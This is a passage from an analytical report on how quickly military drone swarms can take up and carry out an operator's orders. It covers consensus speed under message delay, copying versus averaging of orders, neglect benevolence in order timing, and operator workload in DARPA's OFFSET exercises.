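If 40 robots form a ring and each exchanges messages only with its two neighbors, the eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(2π*m*/40), where *m* runs from 0 to 39, so λ₂ is about 0.025 and λₙ is 4. If every robot instead exchanges messages with every other, all the eigenvalues except the first are 40. The settling times in the table assume that messages arrive instantly.

| Network of 40 robots | Gain, per second | Time until disagreement falls to 5% | Message delay tolerated |
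|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 122 s | 0.39 s |
| Ring, plus a link to the robot opposite | 1 | 31 s | 0.26 s |
| All linked to all | 1 | 0.07 s | 0.04 s |
| Ring | 10 | 12 s | 0.04 s |

Raising the gain tenfold makes the ring ten times faster but cuts the delay it can tolerate to a tenth. It then tolerates no more delay than the fully linked swarm and is still about 160 times slower. Adding a few long links is a better trade-off. Twenty links across the ring make it four times faster and reduce the delay it can tolerate by only a third.

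Olfati-Saber and colleagues found a larger effect in a simulation of 100 robots with 300 links. When some links were rewired at random, so that a few connected distant robots, the group reached agreement about 22 times faster than in a regular network with the same number of links. They advise against giving any robot very many links, because such a hub raises λₙ and makes the whole network fragile to delay. In the air, long links also need stronger radios or relays.

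A ring is an unusually slow arrangement. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also give the eigenvalues for 20 robots scattered at random over a square, each linked to all the others within a certain distance. With a gain of 1, that swarm would need about 12 seconds and tolerate a delay of up to 0.17 seconds.

### What late messages do to real drones

Messages between real drones can arrive later than that. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), eight drones flew outdoors with light, low-power radios. Messages between them took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, and the slowest took more than 2 seconds. On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. More capable radios were available, but their higher power use would have severely shortened the flights. Such tests are rare. Of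 the 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and 1 per cent used more than three drones.

Eight fully linked drones with a gain of 1 could tolerate a delay of about 0.2 seconds, which is less than the delay Phillips and colleagues measured. The designer could lower the gain so that the swarm tolerates a longer delay. In the 40-robot example, if messages arrive half a second late, a fully linked swarm with a low enough gain can still settle in a little over two seconds without overshooting. With the same delay, the ring's gain must stay below 0.79 per second, so the ring needs at least two and a half minutes to settle.

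The delay limit also depends on which of its own headings a robot compares with its neighbour's old one. If it uses its current heading, it only ever turns towards headings that some robot held recently, so the disagreement cannot grow, however late the messages are. With a gain of 1 and a delay of half a second, the ring would take about four minutes to settle instead of swinging ever more widely. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that this version generally does not preserve the average of the starting values. That is a drawback for robots that pool measurements, but hardly for robots that have just received a heading from an operator. A drone might still overshoot, because its momentum keeps it from turning as promptly as the rule assumes. Verdoucq and colleagues estimated that their drones responded to a new position command with a lag of about 1.1 seconds.

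Adding links can cause delay if the robots share a radio channel. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) shows mathematically that if delay grows fast enough with the number of links, robots that listen only to their nearest neighbours can do better than robots that listen to everyone. A large group with ordinary radios may therefore be unable to match the almost instant agreement of the fully linked swarm.

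Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated up to 100 drones that take turns on one channel. If each turn lasts 5 milliseconds, a full cycle of 100 drones takes half a second, so a drone's information about its neighbour can be half a second old. When the drones flew through a narrow gate towards a common goal, collisions began once the cycle exceeded 175 milliseconds with 25 drones and 125 milliseconds with 100. By that measure, 40 drones would already be at risk of colliding, since their cycle lasts 200 milliseconds.

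The late information did much less harm to the swarm's progress towards the goal, slowing it by at most a tenth. A drone needs the position of a particular neighbour to avoid a collision, but only the average density of the crowd to avoid congestion. Delay inside the swarm may therefore limit how tightly the drones can manoeuvre more than it limits their ability to go where the operator sent them.

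Mikołajczyk and colleagues also had each drone predict its neighbours' current positions from their earlier reports. Straight-line prediction lengthened the tolerable cycle by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. A small neural network raised the factor to about 2.3, but its advantage disappeared when measurement errors lasted for a whole cycle, as they would on a real receiver. A wider safety margin made collisions at a bottleneck more frequent. Real drones would probably tolerate less delay than these simulated ones, which could change velocity instantly.

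Robots can also agree faster without extra links or more frequent messages. *Rapid Transitions with Robust Accelerated Delayed Self Reinforcement for Consensus-Based Networks* (Devasia, 2020) discusses adding momentum to the rule each robot follows, so that the robot partly continues the change it made in the previous step. *Cohesive Networks using Delayed Self Reinforcement* (Devasia, 2020) uses past information from neighbours to keep the group together while it changes from one value to another. In simulated examples, this improved cohesion without new links. With both methods, information must still travel across the network, so a long chain of robots remains slower than a compact group.

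### Copying an order or averaging it

The times in the 40-robot example are for robots that settle on an average of their own starting values. An operator wants them to adopt a particular value, and averaging takes even longer if the order enters through one leader. Suppose one robot in the ring holds the ordered heading and ignores its neighbours. The others will eventually match it, but the most persistent part of the disagreement shrinks at only a quarter of the earlier rate. With a gain of 1, the ring needs more than eight minutes. If there are two such leaders and one has missed the latest order, the swarm never agrees.

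Researchers call this tacit leadership, because the other robots do not know which of their neighbours is the leader. Under explicit leadership, the robots near the leader recognise it and copy its speed and direction outright. Their own neighbours then copy them, and the order spreads from robot to robot through the swarm.

Copying can be much faster than averaging. In an example from *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), copying took 20 iterations and averaging took 4,000. If the robots exchanged messages twice a second, the rate at which Phillips and colleagues ran their safety check, copying would take 10 seconds and averaging about 33 minutes. The ratio depends on the network, but copying is also much faster on the ring. It takes 20 rounds, because the farthest robot is 20 links from the leader. If each robot instead adopts the average of its own heading and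 those of its two neighbours, the swarm needs about 1,500 rounds.

When robots copy one another's headings using imperfect sensors, each copy adds a new error. If each robot misjudges its neighbour's heading by about 2 degrees, independently of the others, the error after 20 copies is typically about 9 degrees. Averaging cancels some of these errors.

Experiments support this only in part. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014) found in simulation that averaging was much slower than copying but slightly more tolerant of noise. When people steered the swarm between goals, copying was significantly more effective, and sensor error harmed both methods equally. In Walker, Amraii and colleagues' study with several leaders, however, error harmed copying more and gave operators more trouble when leaders were sparse. These results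 would be expected if errors accumulate from link to link, but there may be other explanations.

There is better evidence that copying reduces cohesion. Sycara reports that copying with sensor errors left the swarm spread over a significantly wider area. Amraii and colleagues found that averaging kept the swarm more cohesive and better connected. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) reports the same advantage and some benefits of averaging at low speeds. Copying may therefore spread an order quickly but leave the robots too scattered for the next task.

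Sensor errors matter much less if the robots can pass on the order by radio. An order such as "heading 270" is still the same after 20 relays. The robots can copy it and use averaging only to remove the small differences that remain. In the ring, at a gain of 1, halving a disagreement takes 28 seconds, compared with 122 seconds to reduce it to a twentieth. But a forged order would spread just as quickly as a genuine one, so the robots need a way to check who sent it.

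### Flying into place

After the drones have taken up an order, they may still have far to go. A drone that starts from rest and stops at its destination needs roughly

*T* = *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*

seconds, where *d* is the distance, *v* its top speed and *a* its acceleration and braking. This holds if the distance is long enough for it to reach top speed. The drones that Phillips and colleagues flew had a top speed of 10 metres per second. If they can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, an assumed figure, a move of 100 metres takes about 13 seconds.

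Suppose that 40 such drones are spread evenly over a square kilometre and the operator wants them all at the centre. A drone in a corner would need about 74 seconds to fly the 707 metres. If three drones are enough, the nearest three will probably be within about 155 metres and arrive in 19 seconds. The settling time therefore depends on how many drones the order needs, and an operator who wants a closer look at a truck can get it long before the whole swarm has gathered.

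Faster aircraft shorten the journey but need more room and time to turn. At 40 metres per second, the flight from the corner would take 18 seconds, not counting acceleration. A fixed-wing drone at that speed, banked at 45 degrees, needs about 13 seconds to turn round. If it is heading the wrong way when the order arrives, turning uses up about a quarter of the time saved by flying faster.

The drones must also avoid one another on the way. Phillips and colleagues tested their safety software by ordering all eight drones to the same point at the same height, as a faulty controller might. Each drone checked for possible collisions over the next four seconds. When it detected one, it braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. The drones avoided every collision but did not carry out the order. An order to gather must therefore give the drones different places or heights,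 or let them divide the places among themselves. If they divide the places by bidding, and each message takes half a second, even a few rounds add seconds.

### Which designs are slow

Verbruggen's premise that a swarm can take quite some time to reach the desired state is true of some designs but misleading for others. Swarms are slowest when an order enters through a few leaders and spreads by averaging between near neighbours, especially if the robots form a long chain. The robots may then need minutes just to agree on what to do. Orders placed in the environment can be just as slow, because the robots have to reach them first.

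A swarm in which every drone can hear a broadcast avoids most of this delay, even if the radio is poor. Suppose each drone misses 40 per cent of messages, as in the flights by Phillips and colleagues, and the losses are independent. If the operator's station sends an order eight times at half-second intervals, the chance that at least one of 40 drones misses all eight is less than 3 per cent. Copying the order from drone to drone is also fast if the swarm is only a few links across. In both cases, the drones will probably take longer to fly into place than to receive the order.

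Flight time is a weak objection to swarms in particular, because individually piloted drones must cover the same distances. A widely spread swarm may respond sooner than a single aircraft, since one of its drones is more likely to be nearby.

However, the fast designs depend on radio, which an enemy may jam. If the broadcast fails, drones can relay the order over short links, which are harder to jam. If those fail too, the drones can only watch one another's movements, and the order spreads slowly by averaging or less accurately by copying. Emergent swarms attract armed forces because they have no links to jam, but for the same reason they are likely to be among the hardest to redirect quickly.

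## Why an order given too early can slow or split a swarm

When a new order arrives, a swarm is usually still carrying out the last one. The robots may have only half agreed on a heading or half formed a line, and the group may then take longer to obey than if the order had come a few seconds later, or even break apart. Waiting before sending an order can therefore help. Verbruggen cites this property, called neglect benevolence, as one reason swarms may not suit urgent tasks.

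### When waiting helps

Walker's experiment with delayed links had shown signs of the effect, and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined it formally. The definition requires a description of how the swarm moves, a measure of performance (such as the time to reach a goal), an order, and the set of states that count as having reached the new goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the order in that state produces a worse result than giving it later. A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

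Neglect tolerance, an older concept, is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It assumes that neglect makes performance worse, which is reasonable for a robot that works by itself and eventually gets stuck or runs out of instructions. A swarm left alone may improve for a while before it gets worse, because its robots are still coordinating.

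A small example, constructed for illustration, shows how waiting can save time. Let *x* be the position of a swarm on a line and *g* its goal. The swarm moves towards the goal at a speed proportional to the distance left:

d*x*/d*t* = −0.1(*x* − *g*).

The swarm is at 10 and heading for −10 when the operator decides it should go to 0 instead. The table shows when it comes within 0.5 of 0 and stays there.

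| Order given after | Position at that moment | Time until the swarm has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 30.0 s |
| 3 s | 4.8 | 25.7 s |
| 5 s | 2.1 | 19.5 s |
| 6.4 s | 0.5 | 6.4 s |
| 8 s | −1.0 | 15.1 s |
| 11 s | −3.3 | 30.0 s |
| 15 s | −5.5 | 39.0 s |

If the operator gives the order at once, the swarm slows down as it approaches its new goal at 0 and takes 30 seconds to get there. If the operator waits, the swarm keeps up its speed because its old goal is still far away, and it reaches the new goal after 6.4 seconds. Giving the order at 5 seconds, 1.4 seconds too early, triples that time, and waiting until 11 seconds saves no time compared with giving the order at once.

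If the swarm had already passed 0 when the goal changed, any delay would be a mistake, because every second would take it further away. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on where the swarm is, where it is going and where the operator now wants it.

### What the mathematics proves

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems, which Sycara, a co-author, describes as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In such a system, each rate of change is a fixed weighted sum of the current values and the input, and the system settles by itself. This class includes the constructed example and the differences in heading among robots that average their headings over a fixed set of links.

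The theorem applies widely, but it guarantees only that waiting helps in some states, not that it helps in most or that it helps much. In the example, waiting saves more than 23 seconds only because the old route runs straight through the new goal. Suppose instead that the swarm moves in two dimensions by the same rule, from (10, 0) towards (−10, 0), and the operator now wants it at (0, 5). The old route misses the new goal by 5 units. The swarm takes 31.1 seconds if the operator gives the order immediately and 28.8 seconds if the operator gives it at the best time, after 4.7 seconds, so waiting saves about 2 seconds.

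Near misses are probably more common than dramatic savings. The positions of 40 robots on a plane are described by 80 numbers, and nearly all of them would have to approach their new values at the same moment to produce a dramatic saving.

The theorem is also not specific to swarms. The constructed example has only one changing quantity, so it could equally describe a single drone. It therefore gives no reason to think a swarm is harder to redirect than a single drone governed by the same equation, although coordination can create other reasons to wait.

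Real drones also have a top speed, which a linear equation leaves out. If the swarm in the first example flew at a steady 1 unit per second and could stop instantly, an order given at once would bring it within 0.5 of the new goal in 9.5 seconds. An order given after 9.5 seconds would do no better. Waiting cannot speed up a swarm whose software already finds the fastest way to any new goal, because the software would stay on the old course for a while if that were quicker. When the aim is speed, neglect benevolence is a sign that the swarm's rules are not the fastest ones for the new task. Designers may have good reasons for such rules, since simple averaging needs little computation and no central planner.

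In Sycara's example of robots changing formation in a room, an order after 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best moment was after 20.6 seconds. She also reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits. In the constructed example on a line, the operator has to give the order between about 4.9 and 8.6 seconds to meet a deadline of 20 seconds. That window is narrow because the operator's screen may show positions more than a second old.

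Nagavalli and colleagues also designed an algorithm that calculates the best moment to give an order. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, point out that the calculation is complex because it has to determine how long the swarm would take to converge after orders given at different times. They suggest the time since the last order as a simpler indicator. This is a sensible guide to whether the robots have finished coordinating, but it can be a poor guide to when a new order would get them to their goal fastest. In the example, the swarm takes 37 seconds to settle near −10. An operator who waited for that before sending it to 0 would need 66 seconds in total, more than twice as long as one who gave the order immediately.

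An operator may thus have reason to wait either because the swarm may be about to pass close to the new goal or because it may need time to regroup. In the first case, the right moment for the order can come while the swarm is still moving. In the second, it comes after the movement has settled.

### How an early order splits the group

The second reason matters most when a swarm could break apart. In a case Sycara describes, the operator gave an order as soon as the goal changed, and the swarm split. Only four robots reached the new goal. When the operator delayed the order, all the robots reached it.

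The theorem does not explain this result because it applies to a linear model of averaging, in which the links between robots are fixed. Real robots can lose contact with one another because their links depend on distance and on what stands between them.

Orders given in quick succession can split a swarm. In another constructed example, two drones fly 30 metres apart at 5 metres per second, with radios that reach 50 metres. After an order to change heading, their courses differ by 40 degrees, so they drift apart at up to 3.4 metres per second. If averaging their headings cuts the difference to 37 per cent of its previous value every 3 seconds, the gap grows by about 10 metres before the courses match. A second order with the same effect would take the drones to the limit of their radio range, and a third would break the link. If the swarm also has a rule that draws distant neighbours together,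 a pause between orders lets the drones close the gap before the next one.

Once the link breaks, waiting no longer helps, because neither drone can correct the other's course. The swarm's rules would need a way to bring the two groups back within range, or the operator would have to send them to a common place. A split is most likely when averaging is slow, messages arrive late or the drones are already near the edge of their range. An order that sends each drone to its own coordinates, without averaging, is much less likely to split the group in this way.

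A split also changes how many robots the operator oversees. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examined how people monitoring a swarm responded to changes in its size, but not what caused those changes. Their workload stayed elevated while the swarm slowly shrank, and a slow increase helped them adjust to a larger swarm. Large changes overrode both effects. Performance hardly changed, but the participants only had to monitor the swarm. An operator whose swarm has just split must also decide what each part should do.

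### A swarm in which waiting backfires

In some swarms, an order must come early to work. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest site. Robots leave a hub to explore, judge the quality of the sites they find and return to recruit others. When enough robots support a site, the whole swarm commits to it. The process is far from linear because support for a site attracts more support and the final choice is all-or-nothing.

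The operator could place a beacon on the map to attract robots. A weak beacon drew in most of the exploring robots that came near it. A strong one also sent some robots from the hub towards the beacon, and these ignored any site outside its range. The weak beacon had an effect mainly at the beginning, because few robots were still exploring later on. An operator who waited for such a swarm to settle would have acted after it had already chosen a site.

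Ashcraft and colleagues therefore looked at how much influence the operator should have. In one simulation, the operator had potentially false information about the sites and kept pushing for one of them. With the strong beacon, the operator could force the swarm to choose any site, however bad, but the swarm found the best site more often with the weak beacon. In another simulation, traps that destroyed robots surrounded the best site, and the operator did not know about them. The swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with the strong beacon and at most 21 per cent with the weak one.

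Limiting the operator's influence reduces the damage from bad orders, including badly timed ones, but it is an awkward remedy for a weapon. When a correct order relies on information that the swarm's sensors lack, the swarm cannot distinguish it from a mistaken one. A commander may also need the swarm to obey because it is about to choose the wrong place.

### Whether people can learn the timing

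If waiting helps in some states and harms in others, an operator has to recognise which state the swarm is in. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. The operator had to divert a simulated swarm into a second formation while it was still moving into the first. The operator chose only when to give the order, and the researchers compared that moment with the calculated optimum.

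People learned to approximate the best timing, but they almost always gave the order too early, according to a later paper by Li, Nam and colleagues that shares some of the same authors, *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*. This bias is a concern for urgent missions, because time pressure seems unlikely to make operators more patient. The task was simpler than a real mission, because the operator already knew which formation to order and had only one order to give.

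People easily see a flock flying in one direction as a group because its members move together. Robots changing formation move in many directions at once and offer few such cues. Nagavalli and colleagues found that displays could improve performance by showing the consensus variables, the values on which the robots are trying to agree. In formation control, for example, each robot can estimate where the centre should be by subtracting its assigned place in the formation from its actual position. The formation is complete when all the estimates coincide. Shown as points converging on one spot, the estimates are much easier to read than the robots' crossing paths.

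Seeing the whole swarm may not be enough. In an experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons, Kolling and Groß (2016), some people could see the entire swarm in their first trial but not in the next two, while others never could. Kolling and colleagues report that seeing the whole swarm did not speed up learning. Trained and expert operators showed evidence of neglect benevolence, which suggests that they had learned to give the swarm time. The two experiments are compatible if operators need to see the quantities that determine the best moment to give an order, which an ordinary picture of the robots does not show directly.

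### Software that times the orders

A computer can run the swarm's equations forward to test many possible moments for an order, which people find hard to do. Later work extended the problem from one order to a series. *Automated Sequencing of Swarm Behaviors for Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) presents an algorithm that finds the best sequence of behaviours, given a library of behaviours and a set of times at which the swarm may switch between them. A faster version finds a sequence that is worse than the best by no more than a known margin.

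*On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) also uses software to set how long each behaviour lasts, so that the swarm visits several goals and reaches the last one as soon as possible. The durations are only locally optimal, meaning no small adjustment would improve them but a quite different schedule might. This method applies to consensus-based behaviours, whereas the first algorithm can handle more general ones.

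Li and colleagues tested whether such software helps people. Twenty-one participants planned routes for ten simulated robots through maps with obstacles by listing behaviours, such as "flock east" or "rendezvous", and how long each should last. Eleven could enter only the durations and let the software choose the behaviours. Participants had up to four minutes for each of 12 maps.

The software did not significantly improve results overall. The group that had it produced slightly shorter paths, but the difference could easily have been chance, and the share of maps completed differed by less than three percentage points. Participants used the software for only 25.3 per cent of their sequences. It took 2 to 8 seconds to respond, and it could lead the robots into a dead end behind an obstacle if participants entered durations too short to reach the goal. Frequent users found shorter paths than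 the others, but participants chose how often to use the software, so the frequent users may simply have been better at the task.

This test asked participants to plan a whole route in advance, which they found unnatural. It is weak evidence about software that times a single order, because a single order leaves far fewer possibilities to search. But people needed 138.5 seconds on average to make their first successful plan with the software and 157.9 seconds without it, and neither would be much use against a threat that arrives in one minute.

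An adversary can also shift the value on which an entire swarm agrees by changing only when some of the robots update, according to the abstract of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis, published by Carnegie Mellon University. Suppose one robot is heading 0 degrees and another 90, and each repeatedly adopts the average of both headings. If they update together, they agree on 45 degrees. If the first always updates before the second, they end up at 60, even though every message is genuine and both robots follow the rule. A jammer might have a similar effect by delaying some messages. Software that had calculated the best time to give an order by assuming undisturbed updates would then be wrong.

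### Whether the result carries over to combat

Verbruggen is right that a badly timed order can have an unintended or harmful effect, but neglect benevolence supports her doubts about urgent tasks less directly than it may seem. When performance is measured by time, waiting is better under the definition only if it makes the swarm arrive sooner. In the first example, the swarm arrives 6.4 seconds after the change of goal if the order is well timed, including the wait, and 30 seconds after it if the order is hasty. Neglect benevolence therefore means that a badly timed order slows the swarm, but it does not add a compulsory pause to the loop delay.

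Some of the wait may also add no delay, because the operator needs time to understand the situation and choose a goal. If that takes six seconds, six seconds of the wait have already passed. An operator directing several groups could use the pause to attend to another one.

Most of these results concern how quickly a whole group reaches a new formation or place, which is often the wrong measure in combat, where a few nearby drones may be enough. This measure also does not account for what happens on the way. While the operator waits for a more efficient moment to turn the swarm, it may fly over a village or into the range of an air defence system. If the enemy jams the link during those seconds, the new order never arrives and the swarm continues to the old goal. The results also do not show that an order to stop must wait, since stopping does not require a new formation.

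The operator could avoid the risk from jamming by sending the order at once and letting the drones hold it until the best moment. That would also remove the guesswork, provided that the software has an accurate model of the swarm. However, the operator would then choose only the action, and the software would set the timing. Timing is a technical detail in a change of formation, but it is part of the decision to attack, because a street that was empty when the operator gave the order may have people in it 20 seconds later.

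The software could instead show the operator when the swarm is predicted to arrive if the order is given now and if it is given later. The operator alone would then decide when to give it, but would need time to read the prediction and might miss the best moment if it lasted only a second. As a compromise, the software could hold routine movement orders up to a fixed limit, but cancel any order to use force that the drones could not carry out immediately.

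## How long the operator needs to notice, understand and decide

An operator can approve a well-prepared proposal in seconds but may need minutes to find out why half a swarm has stopped moving. The operator's part of the loop delay therefore varies far more than message travel time normally does. It depends on how many drones need a decision at once, how clearly the screen shows their condition, and whether the operator can leave the details to software.

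### From the alert to the order

The operator has to notice that something has happened, understand it, choose a response and enter the order. In the convoy example, the operator might spend two of the ten seconds allowed for the decision noticing the alert, four looking at the truck, two choosing and two entering the order. On these invented figures, even entering the order instantly would save only two seconds.

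The time people need to act after passively watching a system is best known from studies of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they had been looking at something else or holding a device. A swarm operator will probably need more time. A driver who looks up can usually tell from the road what the car should do, but an operator has to work out from dozens of icons which drones are involved and what they were doing.

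Entering an order can take one step or many. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the operator draws a symbol on a map to order, for example, an overhead scan. Software recognises the symbol and replaces it with an icon. The operator can click the icon to set details such as altitude, circle the drones that should take part, and drag the icon if it is misplaced. The drones start bidding for the work only after the operator selects "Execute Now". Composing a whole plan takes much longer. In the route-planning test by Li and colleagues, people needed more than two minutes to produce their first successful plan, even with software to help.

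### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is an estimate of how many independent robots one operator can serve:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time, or neglect tolerance, is how long a robot can work without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is the sum of these two times divided by interaction time. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 10 seconds, fan-out is 70/10, or 7. While one robot works alone for a minute, the operator can deal with six others for ten seconds each and then return to it.

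Operators can leave more capable robots alone for longer. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which operators could command eight to twelve robots at once, but at most a few drones if the drones lacked path planning and obstacle avoidance.

The formula overestimates fan-out because it omits the time needed to switch attention. If the operator needs another five seconds to recall what each robot was doing, interaction time rises to 15 seconds and fan-out falls to 5. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If all seven need it at the same moment, the last one waits a minute for the operator.

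When robots depend on one another, like those pushing the same box, an order to one can require the operator to correct the others. If every ten-second instruction to one robot also requires a two-second correction to each of the others, an instruction takes 10 + 2(*n* − 1) seconds with *n* robots. A full round takes *n* times as long, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of robots. With four robots, the operator spends 48 seconds on the other three before returning to the first, within its neglect time of 60 seconds. With five, the other four take 72 seconds, which is too long. The operator can therefore serve only four robots, although the formula gives seven.

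The formula fails for a different reason when robots coordinate by themselves. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* that fan-out doesn't apply if the operator treats the whole swarm as a single unit. But in their field tests, operators often had to go back to directing single vehicles late in a mission, which made neglect time matter again.

### Twenty requests at once

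Approving each action separately creates a queue, however well the drones coordinate. If 20 drones send requests at once and the operator takes ten seconds to decide each one, the last answer comes after 200 seconds and the average one after 105. If the decision window is one minute, only six requests get an answer in time. A second operator would roughly halve these times, if the two didn't have to discuss who takes which request.

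Requests can also pile up when they arrive one by one. If they arrive at random and each decision takes *S* seconds, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is

*W* = *ρS* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that decisions take up. With ten-second decisions, the average wait is 5 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, 45 seconds for one who is busy 90 per cent of the time, and 95 seconds at 95 per cent. An operator who is to respond quickly therefore needs a lot of idle time, which may look wasteful until something urgent happens.

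Real swarms can produce requests faster than an operator can handle them. In a field test that Taranta and colleagues describe, 100 vehicles detected about 600 objects in roughly the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If each detection had needed a ten-second decision, the operator would have had 100 minutes of work. Even if only one in five had needed a decision, the operator would have been busy for the full 20 minutes.

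Software could sort the requests by urgency or combine several into one. Sorting helps if the software can recognise what is urgent, but the operator then relies on the software to choose what to look at. Combining requests makes sense if 20 drones need approval to photograph the same building. But if the drones have found 20 different vehicles, an operator who approves the combined request in ten seconds has spent an average of half a second on each vehicle.

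### One commander and more than a hundred vehicles

Some of the best evidence on how much one person can handle comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles for operations in cities. Two teams, CCAST and RISE, built complete systems and took them to a final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

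| | CCAST | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | Raytheon BBN | Northrop Grumman |
| Most vehicles under one operator | 226, some of them simulated | 174 (84 air, 90 ground) |
| Main interface | Virtual-reality headset and hand controllers | Symbols drawn on a map |
| Communication | Mobile-phone technology with a base station | Mesh between vehicles |

The CCAST commander wore a headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started them one by one. The commander could also select a building or an area and choose a tactic for it. A central program then picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment and enough battery. Walker and colleagues report that two clicks could send five drones to inspect a building, one for the roof and four for the sides. Adams, who led the study of the commanders' workload,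 compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of CCAST's two commanders during 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background noise. Software used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, with a score of 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached that level. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

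The average does not show the busiest periods, which matter most for urgent decisions. On the day visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles on that shift, at least a dozen of them simulated. The longest spell of overload in the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander was trying to issue orders through a system that kept failing.

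The commanders were also unusually well prepared. Both had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Another team member chose which plans and tactics to use, and others looked after the vehicles. RISE also had a separate commander, who decided what the swarm should do, while the operator turned those decisions into orders. An engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, and eight or nine people supported them in the field. "One operator" therefore refers only to the person who entered the orders, and running the swarm took more people.

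The exercise also made it easy to identify targets. Printed tags stood in for fighters, bombs and civilians, and a drone identified each one by reading the code on its tag. The commander did not have to judge from a blurred picture whether somebody was carrying a weapon. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few live video feeds would add to the workload. Earlier exercises showed that such feeds were of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and vehicles often lost contact.

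The workload estimates are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft. Stress also seemed to raise the estimates of physical effort. More importantly for urgent decisions, a commander with an acceptable workload may still respond slowly. The study did not systematically time the commanders' reactions to events, although its log of the shifts contains some clues.

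### Working out what the swarm is doing

Judging by the log, understanding the situation can take much longer than entering an order. On the visitors' day, the commander's longest spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, which the commander spent trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries.

Operators had difficulty partly because different problems looked alike on the display. Walker and colleagues write that when a vehicle stopped, the operator had to guess whether it had crashed, broken down or lost its connection. Some orders failed without any message. A vehicle could also appear to ignore an order because it was still carrying out one of higher priority. The program that assigned the vehicles had no information about some of the faults, so operators who had noticed an unreliable vehicle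 preferred to pick others by hand. This was slow, and one commander complained of being "stuck in the mud" and unable to attend to anything else.

Old data made matters worse. During one communication failure, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, a longer delay than in Walker's experiment with a simulated swarm. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards, but the team had gone on giving orders.

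On a windy day, the commander launched a mission at 13:31, and drones of one older model began falling from the sky almost immediately. The display was not receiving the drones' positions, and the commander could not give orders until that was fixed. The attempt to recall the remaining drones of that model began at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch. People on the ground had noticed the problem and were asking for the recall, so slow human judgement explains little of this delay. A calculation that allowed ten seconds for the decision and a fraction of a second for the radio would have left out nearly all of the delay.

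*From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct laboratory evidence of how people experience a swarm. Eighteen people tried to keep small robots inside an arena by pressing a button that made the robots turn. Between 1 and 15 robots were active in each trial, which lasted one, three or five minutes. The task generally felt harder and more arousing when more robots were active. Time seemed to pass faster with several robots than with one, but the number of robots had no significant effect on people's estimates of how many minutes had passed. That last result is mildly reassuring for work with deadlines, although a longer or more dangerous task might distort people's sense of time more.

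To choose the right order, the operator also has to predict how the swarm will respond. Researchers often divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) cite a larger study of theirs in which perception and prediction in particular correlated with better performance. The correlation does not prove that better prediction improved performance, but it fits the finding by Nagavalli and colleagues that displaying the consensus variables could help operators.

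### Why people accept the machine's proposal

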